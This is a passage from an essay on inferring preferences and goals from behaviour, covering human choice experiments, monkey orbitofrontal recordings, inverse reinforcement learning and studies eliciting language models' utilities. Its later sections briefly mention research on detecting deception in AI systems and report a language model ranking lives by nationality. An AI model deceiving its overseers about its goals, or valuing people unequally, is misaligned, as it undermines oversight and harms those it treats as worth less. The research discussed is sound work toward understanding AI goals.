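That may reflect the weakness of the test more than anything about people. One could nearly reproduce the 1971 table by assuming that almost all the students preferred the riskier bet but chose more or less at random. This is hard to believe, because most never described a preference as slight, and they rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't. However, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people take significantly longer over choices involved in reversals, as one would expect if they valued the options almost equally.

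O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations. Assuming that errors and preferences follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. They point out that these assumptions could be at fault instead. But choosing made people look more cautious than valuing did when the alternative to a sure sum was a gamble with two outcomes, and less cautious when the gamble had three, a reversal that nobody seems to have predicted.

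Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, defend a more specific version of the noise account. They think people are unsure how to compare very different options, and when unsure give valuations near the middle of the range they are offered. A 23 per cent chance of $19.50 is hard to compare with a certain sum of money, so people price it too high, closer to the middle of the range. A 98 per cent chance of $4.50 is almost a certain sum, so people price it accurately.

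If this explanation is right, the reversal should disappear when people value the bets in other units. In an experiment with 151 people, most chose the safer bets but gave the riskier ones higher cash values. Others said what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet, and their answers favoured the safer bets, in line with the choices. Valuations of delayed payments also agreed with choices when people gave the valuations in days instead of dollars.

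This result also fits the argument by Slovic and his colleagues that people give more weight to whatever feature of an option is in the same units as the answer, so asking for probabilities should favour the bet with the better odds. But the uncertainty people reported supports Shubatt and Yang in particular. People said they were 56 per cent more uncertain about the riskier bets than the safer ones when they answered in money, and 16 per cent less uncertain when they answered in probabilities. On Shubatt and Yang's account, a single preference lies behind all the answers. Direct choices between two bets reflect it with random errors but no bias, whereas valuations are biased in a direction that depends on the units.

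### Cells that track value

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent compares values before choosing. Researchers can also study brain activity. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from more than 900 cells in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, made while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

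Suppose a monkey takes one drop of juice A over three drops of juice B, takes six drops of B over one of A, and is equally likely to take either when the choice is between one drop of A and four of B. One drop of A is then worth four drops of B to this monkey. We can use this exchange rate to calculate the value of any offer in drops of B.

| Offer | Monkey takes | Value of A on offer | Value of B on offer | Value of what it takes |
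|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 drop of A or 8 of B | B | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 drops of A or 4 of B | A | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found cells whose firing followed each of the last three columns, and others that signalled only which juice the monkey took. The cells that followed the last column fired about equally for eight drops of one juice and two drops of another, which have nothing obvious in common except that this monkey treated them as equally good.

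In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys consume rewards until they were partly sated. The monkeys' choices showed that some rewards had lost more value than others, and the responses of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex changed to match. In humans, according to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in part of the same region tracks the rate at which people trade money for the sight of attractive faces.

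Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that none of this requires the brain to represent value. One reason is that we can calculate an exchange rate whenever an animal's choices are consistent enough, however the animal makes them. The animal might learn directly what to do in each situation. For example, a monkey that gets plenty of juice after looking left may become more likely to look left the next time it sees those offers, without storing any estimate of what they are worth. Cells that respond to how alert or eager the monkey is would still tend to follow the exchange rate calculated from its choices.

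The argument resembles Clarke's point that we can always sort brain states into groups and label them with utilities. It shows that correlations between neural firing and value are weak evidence that valuation underlies choice, since the experimenters calculated the values from the choices they wanted to explain. To get stronger evidence, researchers have to change the firing and measure the effect on choices.

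Ballesta and colleagues passed a current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. A high current made choices more erratic, which could mean that it disrupted the valuing and comparing of offers, but general impairment of the brain would also make choices erratic. A low current gave a more informative result, because it raised the apparent value of individual offers and so biased choices in a predictable direction.

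The prediction depends on each cell spreading its firing over the range of values available at the time, as *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes. Suppose that offers of juice A range in value from 0 to 10 and offers of juice B from 0 to 4, and that the cells for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times a second. If the current adds two spikes a second to both, this adds the equivalent of 1 unit of value for A but only 0.4 for B. The monkey should therefore choose the juice with the wider range more often, and it did. An increase in alertness or a pull to one side of the screen wouldn't obviously have this effect.

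A follow-up study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022), found that a weak current could also disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing the value of either. This suggests that valuing and comparing are separate steps, as we would expect if monkeys chose somewhat like the calculator that stores Eve's utilities.

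Results from rodents are less consistent. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats' choices between goods did not change. They had earlier switched off another part, with the same result. The method clearly worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off a similar area in mice, in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, the exchange rates between juices changed erratically. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed both this area and a connected one deeper in the brain for economic decisions.

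Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, suggest that the area represents how a task is organised, which lets an animal predict outcomes and their value. Animals would then need the area to work out an option's value, but not when they already know it from experience. This might reconcile some of the results, though it would also mean that many familiar choices don't depend on the value cells.

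Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably underlies decisions about careers and marriage. The stimulation results make it likely that monkeys compare values when choosing juice, and defenders of Hayden and Niv's alternative now have to explain why the bias depends on the range of offers. Extending this to marriage is a guess, because people choosing a spouse seldom have the monkeys' repeated experience with the options.

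### Wanting a reward and liking it

Even if the brain computes values, those values may have little to do with pleasure. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that "subjective value" in economics refers to what an individual chooses, not how pleasant it feels. *Economic and social values in the brain* distinguishes the value people experience when they get a reward from the value they anticipate and the value that guides their decision. These values usually go together, but the psychologist Kent Berridge has shown that they can diverge.

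Berridge needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on what an animal chooses or works for. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In experiments that began in the late 1980s, he and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar solution reached their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward but showed no more pleasure than other mice when they got it.

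Berridge calls what dopamine provides "wanting" and what the facial reactions show "liking". He and Robinson think addiction involves a great deal of wanting with little or no extra liking.

In a 2013 experiment by Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they kept well away from it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up and nibbled it, although they had only ever known it to bring disgusting salt water. They can't have been relying on a memory of the salt tasting good, so their brains must have combined what the lever predicted with the new state of their bodies.

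If preference is whatever guides choice, as the behavioural view holds, then in Berridge's rats it seems to be wanting rather than liking. Hausman's account of preference as a total ranking leads to the same answer, since liking would matter only so far as it affected what the rats did. The case is harder for functionalists who rely on everyday psychology, because they expect a preference both to lead to choice and to make getting the preferred thing pleasant, and no single state in these rats does both.

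But wanting in Berridge's sense isn't quite a ranking either. In 1991 John Salamone and colleagues let rats choose between pressing a lever for tasty pellets and eating ordinary food lying in the cage. Normal rats mostly pressed the lever. With their dopamine reduced, they mostly ate the ordinary food. Yet when both foods are freely available, rats treated like this still choose the pellets. Their ranking of the foods seems to have survived, but they were less willing to work for the pellets. Guala would presumably count that as a change in preference, since he measures preference partly by what an agent will give up, but it wouldn't be one under a theory that took "pellets" and "ordinary food" as the options.

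### When choosing comes first

A choice may also lead to an evaluation, instead of following from one. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph.

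People noticed the switch as it happened only 13 per cent of the time, or about a quarter of the time if we include those who later said they had suspected something. The rest readily explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. One participant said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally picked wore none. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

Choice blindness undermines these people's explanations as evidence, but it does not show that they had no preference when they pointed. Something made them point to one face, and the switch came afterwards. Hausman and Beck are right that we can learn about preferences by asking people, but a confident, detailed answer about why someone chose may be an invention. Reports of feelings may be more reliable when made before a choice, since nobody has yet told the person what she decided.

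In later experiments, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between the same faces again. Those who had accepted a switch tended to choose the face they wrongly believed they had chosen before. People may partly learn what they like by noticing what they do, as the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s.

The idea that choosing changes preference predates research on choice blindness. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. Ratings usually rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists repeated this free-choice experiment for half a century, and most concluded that people adjust their preferences to feel better about their choices.

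In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings would move like this even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp at 5 each. Ratings are imprecise, so her true liking for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She chooses the one she truly likes more, or either if she likes them equally.

| True liking for the toaster and the lamp | True liking for the one she chooses | True liking for the one she rejects |
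|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If a person gives two items the same rating, chooses one, and then rates both again with fresh errors, the chosen item might score 5.5 on average and the rejected one 4.5. This gap appears only because her choice gave us information that her first ratings had missed. To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing anything. Ratings of the items they later chose still rose relative to those they rejected, even though the choice came too late to cause the change.

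Their criticism applied to nearly all the earlier experiments, but the effect also appeared in better-designed ones. In the same year, Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people choose between two holiday destinations without seeing which was which, so the choices couldn't reflect existing preferences. Participants still rated the destination they had "chosen" more highly afterwards, but not when a computer had made the choice. In 2021, Adi Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoided the problem and found a modest average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

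This supports the mentalist view in one way. If merely believing that you chose Greece makes you rate it higher, then the belief changes something other than the choice itself. But it also means that when someone's feelings match her past choices, an observer can't assume that the feelings came first.

### Results that would tell against each view

The evidence favours a fairly modest mentalism. Monkeys, and probably people, often evaluate options before choosing, but they seem to do much of this as they choose, and the result depends on the question, the state of the body and their earlier choices. This is very different from having a single stable ranking that covers everything. Hausman could say that he always regarded such a ranking as an idealisation, but if reversals are common even in simple choices, it is less useful than he hoped.

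Mentalism would be hard to defend if animals still made sensible choices between new combinations of goods after researchers silenced the value cells and any others that carried the same information. It would also count against mentalism if stimulation could change choices only one menu at a time, as in the machine that stores a separate choice for each of Eve's menus.

If preferences are constructed, as Slovic argued, no single ranking should account for a person's answers in money, in probabilities and in direct choices, even after allowing for error. Researchers could test this by having the same people choose between and price the same bets many times, which would let them measure each person's errors instead of assuming what they look like. If a single ranking did account for all three kinds of answer, Slovic would have been wrong about gambles, and the noise account would be right.

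No experiment of this sort could refute the behavioural view as a claim about what economists mean by "preference", but one could make it less attractive. Its defenders want patterns that summarise many choices simply. A monkey's choices between juices, the effort it makes for each and the delay it tolerates might all follow different patterns, yet shift together when one group of cells is stimulated. A researcher who knew about the cells could then predict what the monkey would do in a new task. Without that knowledge, the researcher would have to observe the monkey in the new task and add a fourth pattern.

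## Why an agent's goals cannot be read off its actions alone

Neuroscientists can look for signs of value inside a monkey's brain, but computer scientists have mostly inferred an agent's goals from its behaviour, as economists do.

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for the reward function that the agent is pursuing. Skalse and Abate (2024) relate it to revealed preference in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like Afriat's construction, it turns a record of choices into numbers that the chooser appears to maximise. AIhub points out that it usually deals with long sequences of decisions, whereas work on eliciting preferences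 typically deals with single ones.

A program that only copies a driver's actions may fail on an unfamiliar road. If it were given the driver's goals, it could use them to choose actions there, and might even drive better than the driver.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an agent behaves optimally and found that a large set of reward functions usually fits its behavior. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of reading notes on the paper, they pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then earns the same amount and is therefore optimal. An observer who knew only that a Zen monk was behaving optimally could not rule out that he was indifferent to everything.

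Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. But it is only a convenient rule, because an agent's real goals need not be the ones that maximise this margin.

### A goal and a way of pursuing it

People don't behave optimally, and their mistakes are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore asked what an observer could learn about the goals of someone whose rationality is unknown. They modelled behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes both the agent's good sense and its biases. If the observer sees policy π, any pair (p, R) with p(R) =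 π could be the correct one.

Suppose Paul can go for a run or watch television each evening, and always watches television. Here are four pairs that fit.

| Reward for running | Reward for television | Planner | What Paul does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward | Watches television |
| 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward | Watches television |
| 0 | 0 | Watches television whatever the rewards are | Watches television |
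| 3 | 1 | Takes 4 off the reward of anything that needs effort now | Watches television |

In the first row, Paul likes television and is rational. In the second, he hates it and reliably does what he hates. In the third, he has no goals and follows a fixed rule. In the last, which many people would recognise from their own lives, he would rather run but can't get himself off the sofa.

Watching Paul for longer won't show which explanation of his behaviour is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows his whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise, which is as much evidence as Thoma's patterns of choice contain. If the television broke, the rational Paul and the Paul who minimises −R would both turn to the next best thing, because the option with the lowest −R is always the option with the highest R. The fixed rule could also tell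 Paul to do this when the television is broken.

Asking the agent what his goals are won't settle the question by itself either. His answer is another action, and a planner can produce insincere answers as easily as it produces the rest of his behavior.

Every possible reward function fits Paul's behavior, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does what Paul does. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues' work on agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward. If a helper knows nothing about the reward, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

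### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't identify Paul's goals by applying Occam's razor and choosing the simplest pair of goals and decision procedure that fits his actions.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers explanations of an agent's policy that pair a reward function with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. It measures a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Applying the planner to the reward recovers the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But we can also turn the policy into a pair with a few extra instructions. We can set the reward to zero and write a planner that ignores it and follows the policy.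 Or we can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Both pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be, and we can't learn anything about what the agent wants from either.

The fixed rule need not be very complex, even though Eve's list machine was when it had to cover hundreds of options. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the length of the shortest program that would write the list, not on the length of the list. If that program works by running Eve's calculator on every menu, the list counts as only slightly more complex than the calculator.

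Reversing a pair of planner and reward also adds little complexity. We need only put a minus sign in front of the reward and make the planner minimise it, so a preference for simple pairs hardly distinguishes what someone wants from what he wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the right pair for a human is probably more complex than the empty ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people would pay, but the right pair would also have to separate the part of each price that reflects how much they like chocolate from the part that reflects the digits. This extra information needs a longer program.

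This last step is a conjecture, as they say, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character, but only if they already knew the right pair. The point about minus signs doesn't rely on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the right pair.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, contrasts preferences with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But the choice between rows of the table matters to a friend who wants to make Paul's life better, because the first row suggests buying him a bigger television and the last suggests dragging him out for a run.

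Yet people judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

### What a known planner leaves open

Even if we are sure that an agent maximises its expected reward, several reward functions may fit its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behaviour the same.

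Potential shaping changes an agent's rewards without changing its best course of action. We give each situation s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then gets a bonus for entering a situation and loses it on leaving. Over a long journey these gains and losses cancel, except for −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every route. The best route therefore stays the best, even if the environment changes.

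Lena, a courier, can take a ferry across a bay or drive around it. The ferry arrives on time on half its trips and very late on the rest.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing on time | 10 | 0 |
| Crossing very late | 0 | 10 |
| Driving | 4 | 4 |
| Average for the ferry, on time 50% of the time | 5 | 5 |
| Average for the ferry, on time 90% of the time | 9 | 1 |

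Both reward functions give the ferry 5 and driving 4, so Lena takes the ferry under either. She may want to please her customers, or she may earn an hourly wage and like sitting on the boat. We can't tell which from her crossings, however many we watch. But if the company buys a faster ferry, she will keep taking it if she wants to please her customers, and start driving if she wants the longer paid trip.

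Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's results change in a new environment, we can pick any number and find a reward function that fits the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. To make the better ferry worth −100 to Lena, we set the reward for crossing on time to −126.25 and for crossing late to 136.25. The average under the old timetable is still 5. The theorem requires that the reward for an action can depend on what happens next, as it does here.

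Recent work has made these limits more precise without removing them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour in a fixed environment identifies the reward only up to potential shaping, however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general kinds of situations and actions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards that fit the behaviour. This gives researchers a specific reward to estimate, but the selection rule is a convention.

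### Narrowing the range

The usual reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to assume that the agent is roughly rational. Many methods assume that it takes an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the better one. Under this assumption, we can infer more about the values of an agent that makes mistakes than about those of a perfect one. A perfect agent always takes the better of two options, however small the difference, so we learn only which one it values more. With β = 1, an agent that takes the better option 73 per cent of the time must value it 1 unit more, and one that takes it 88 per cent of the time must value it 2 units more. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

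People also make errors in weighing delayed rewards. Many would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. The standard models can't produce both choices because they discount each day of delay at the same rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that for agents like this, behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the policy that would be best for them. So a more realistic model of how people plan doesn't necessarily make the reward easier to find.

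Observing the agent in several environments helps more, if we know the planner. Suppose the ferry's punctuality varies from month to month. The first reward function is right if Lena takes the ferry only when it is on time more than 40 per cent of the time, and the second is right if she takes it only when it is on time less than 60 per cent of the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward will work in new environments even if researchers can't determine it completely. Observing Paul in several environments doesn't help, because his four possible planners lead to the same actions in every environment.

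*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with games in which recovering a player's exact reward can be impossible. It looks instead for a reward that would lead the player to respond to others in approximately the same way. This is a sensible aim for predicting the game, but it won't reveal what the player wanted from it.

So far we have taken the agent's beliefs for granted, but behaviour doesn't settle those either, as Nora's bet on the rain showed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) showed that the problem remains even if we know the agent's goal and know that it acts optimally. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works on its present patients. We can think of these patients as five equally common types, two with healthy blood pressure and three without. We want to predict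 what the system will do when every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

| | Types that treatment A helps | Types that treatment B helps |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients with healthy blood pressure | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other present patients | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Everyone on the new drug, on one possible set of beliefs | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Everyone on the new drug, on another possible set | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

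Both sets of beliefs agree with everything the system has seen and done, but they lead to opposite choices. Its behaviour still limits what it could believe about the new patients. Bellot and colleagues' bounds imply that it thinks the share helped by B would be at most 80 percentage points higher than the share helped by A, and at most 40 points lower. Such bounds are sometimes tight enough to rule an action out, but these leave both choices open. An observer could vary the system's information, for example by showing it a trial of the two treatments in patients on the drug, and could predict its choice by knowing what it learned.

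Language models' goals may be harder to infer than animals' goals. Animals mostly want to eat, mate and stay alive, so we can often guess their goals and infer their beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are frequently unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of language models.

The remaining option is to look for evidence inside the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests that look for goal-relevant representations within a language model without assuming any particular reward function. Researchers can then judge the model's actions against its internal representation of its surroundings as well as the facts. In principle, internal evidence could also show whether an agent weighs rewards or follows a fixed rule, which Paul's behaviour could not show.

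### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Some researchers now try to infer language models' preferences and errors together. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* with Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model played three games with a scripted partner. In one game, both players get 10 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute to a common fund. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one token to the two players combined, and contributions also help or harm the environment. The instructions stated the rule the partner would follow, which removed most of the uncertainty about the model's beliefs.

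For the reward, Abels and colleagues used, apart from a scaling factor,

U = m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + e × E.

Here X is the model's own payoff, Y the partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weights on money, inequality and the environment are m, q and e, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. The planner allowed for five kinds of departure from perfect play: choosing inconsistently, undervaluing later rounds, ignoring later rounds, repeating the last move, and choosing at random.

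A low contribution might mean that a model cares little about its partner, or that it isn't thinking about later rounds. When both explanations fit, choosing between them requires assumptions. Abels and colleagues' method starts by assuming that large departures from good play are unlikely, so it tends to explain choices by preferences where it can. It also excludes a planner that minimises reward, because β can't be negative. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Abels and colleagues accept that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

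The models also took 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences, mostly one-off choices about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. Preferences fitted to these tests predicted play in the games poorly. When the instructions didn't tell the models what to value, all three gave about equal weight to their own and the other person's payoff in the tests, but almost no weight to their partner's payoff in the games. In the last round of every game, the models also earned more than their test preferences predicted. There is nothing left to plan for in the last round, so poor planning can't explain the gap.

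The instructions gave the models 23 different sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Without refitting, estimates of a model's preferences and errors from one game usually predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that it pursued its instructed priorities perfectly. The exceptions were Qwen in a game about a shared resource, and Muse when the estimates came from that game and the predictions were for the common fund game.

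This is good evidence that something carries over from game to game, but it's less clear that what carries over is a preference. Abels and colleagues transferred the estimated errors along with the estimated preferences, so consistent mistakes could account for part of the success. The games are also fairly similar, since in all three the model picks a number from 0 to 10 and the outcomes are money and environmental effects.

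Abels and colleagues found that, within each game, fitting both preferences and errors gave better predictions than fitting only the errors, with preferences fixed at the instructed values, or only the preferences, with play assumed to be nearly perfect. But two pairs of preferences and errors that always lead to the same choices would get the same score on every such test.

### Trouble for both views

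A defender of the behavioural view might deny that Paul poses a problem. If his preferences are just his pattern of choices, all four rows of his table describe the same preferences, much as three sets of numbers described Jill's ranking of foods. On this view, someone who knew his whole policy would know everything about his preferences. And if Paul would not complain about his evenings or hide the remote control under any circumstances, it is hard to say what his wish to run would consist of.

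Suppose, though, that Paul does complain, and does sometimes hide the remote control. These actions are also part of the pattern, and they suggest the opposite preference. To say what he prefers, a defender of the behavioural view has to count some of his actions as expressing his preferences and others as lapses, but the pattern doesn't show which are which. The same difficulty arises with the students who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. The defender can instead report the whole pattern without sorting the actions, but then can't tell a friend what Paul would like.

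Mentalists can say there is a fact about whether Paul wants to run, but they have to explain how anyone could know it. Dietrich and List argue that we should believe in preferences because our best theories of choice need them. In Paul's case, several theories predict his behaviour equally well and attribute different preferences to him. The argument may still support the claim that he has some preference, but we can't use it to determine which one.

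Looking inside the agent would help with some of the rows. If Paul were a robot, an engineer could tell a fixed rule from a stored reward by changing one number, as with Eve's two machines. This is less useful for the first two rows. One robot might store 1 for television and choose the option with the highest number, while another stores −1 and chooses the lowest. This difference in wiring seems a poor reason to say that the second robot hates television. A functionalist should probably say that both robots prefer television, because the stored number leads both to choose it, so functionalists and defenders of the behavioural view can agree on this pair.

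Hausman's total rankings already include whatever sways the agent, so his planner always picks the top-ranked option, and any bias has to be counted as part of the ranking. At the extreme, this becomes the uninformative pair of planner and reward in which whatever the agent does gets a reward of 1. Hausman can avoid this extreme by requiring preferences to be stable and independent of context. But he regards those conditions as idealisations, so when Paul seems to violate them, someone still has to judge whether his preferences have changed or he has made a mistake.

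## What the choices of language models show about their preferences

Nobody could present Samuelson's consumer with every choice he might face, but researchers can come much closer with a language model. They can give it thousands of choices, and if they present each one in a new conversation, the model can't match its answers to earlier ones. Since 2025, several groups have used this method to study whether language models have preferences.

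### From answers to scores

Most of these experiments offer a model two options, labelled A and B, and ask which it prefers. Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, a tendency called position bias. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders, or choose the order at random. They then look for scores, one for each option, that would account for the answers.

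One common way to find such scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a positive number called its strength. If A and B have strengths s(A) and s(B), then

chance of choosing A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

To allow for position bias, we can multiply the strength of the first option by a constant k. Suppose a language model can answer either a question about how vaccines work or one about which vacuum cleaner to buy. It picks the vaccine question 90 per cent of the time when that question comes first, and 50 per cent of the time when it comes second. Strengths of 3 and 1, with k = 3, fit both figures:

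- Vaccine question first: (3 × 3) ÷ (3 × 3 + 1) = 0.9
- Vaccine question second: 3 ÷ (3 + 3 × 1) = 0.5

Without position bias, the model would pick the vaccine question 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of the time. Researchers often convert strengths to Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. A tenfold difference in strength is 400 points, and a threefold difference is about 191.

We need at least three options to test whether the formula fits. If the vacuum cleaner question is twice as strong as a question about dating, the strengths are 3 for the vaccine question, 1 for the vacuum cleaner question and 0.5 for the dating question. The language model should then choose the vaccine question over the dating question 3 ÷ 3.5, or 86 per cent, of the time. If it usually picks the dating question instead, its choices form a cycle, and no strengths will fit them well.

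The scores measure how reliably a model picks one option over another, which may differ from how much it cares. If the shopper who always takes the tin of soup on the left were scored this way, that tin would get a very high score, even if she would switch tins to save a cent.

### Five hundred states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this approach to 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B", repeating the question ten times in each order. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. They used 8,965 of these to fit the scores, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

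They used a model related to the Bradley-Terry model, in which each outcome's utility is a bell curve. The language model chooses between two outcomes as if it drew a number from each one's curve and took the outcome with the higher number. They then used the fitted utilities to predict answers about other pairs. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, 92.0 per cent of these predictions were right, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random.

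The predictions were more accurate for models that did better on a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of about 0.76 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Cycles were also rarer in these models. In the largest models, they made up less than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues checked, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss settled each comparison. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

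Some of the values looked alarming. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. On this measure, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, though it might deny ranking nationalities if someone asked it directly.

Such figures depend heavily on a, which measures how much the model responds to numbers. Suppose b is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States. If a is 1 for both countries, one Japanese life is worth about 1.3 American lives. If a is 0.1, it is worth about ten. A model with a slight bias towards one country could therefore appear to have an extreme exchange rate just because it responds little to the number of people. On the behavioural view, the exchange rate is part of the model's preferences either way, but concluding that the model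 has contempt for Americans would be misleading.

The answers also depend on what a model believes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model which thinks cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to "cancer has been cured". We would learn little from that about its attitude to cancer, just as we learned little about Tony's taste in pizza from his trip to Pizza Bella Napoli.

Another difficulty is that the models had to choose. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it picked the same option in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference. They support this by showing that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into ties, improved the fitted utilities' predictions of other choices.

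That is good evidence that the answers reflect no strong preference, but indifference is only one possible explanation. Savage's test for indifference was to add a little money to one option. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when the sum was $3,500, it could hardly be indifferent between the car and each sum, since it presumably prefers $3,500 to $3,000. It would then be more like the donor who couldn't rank the pyramids against the giant panda, and it would be a mistake to call the car and the money tied.

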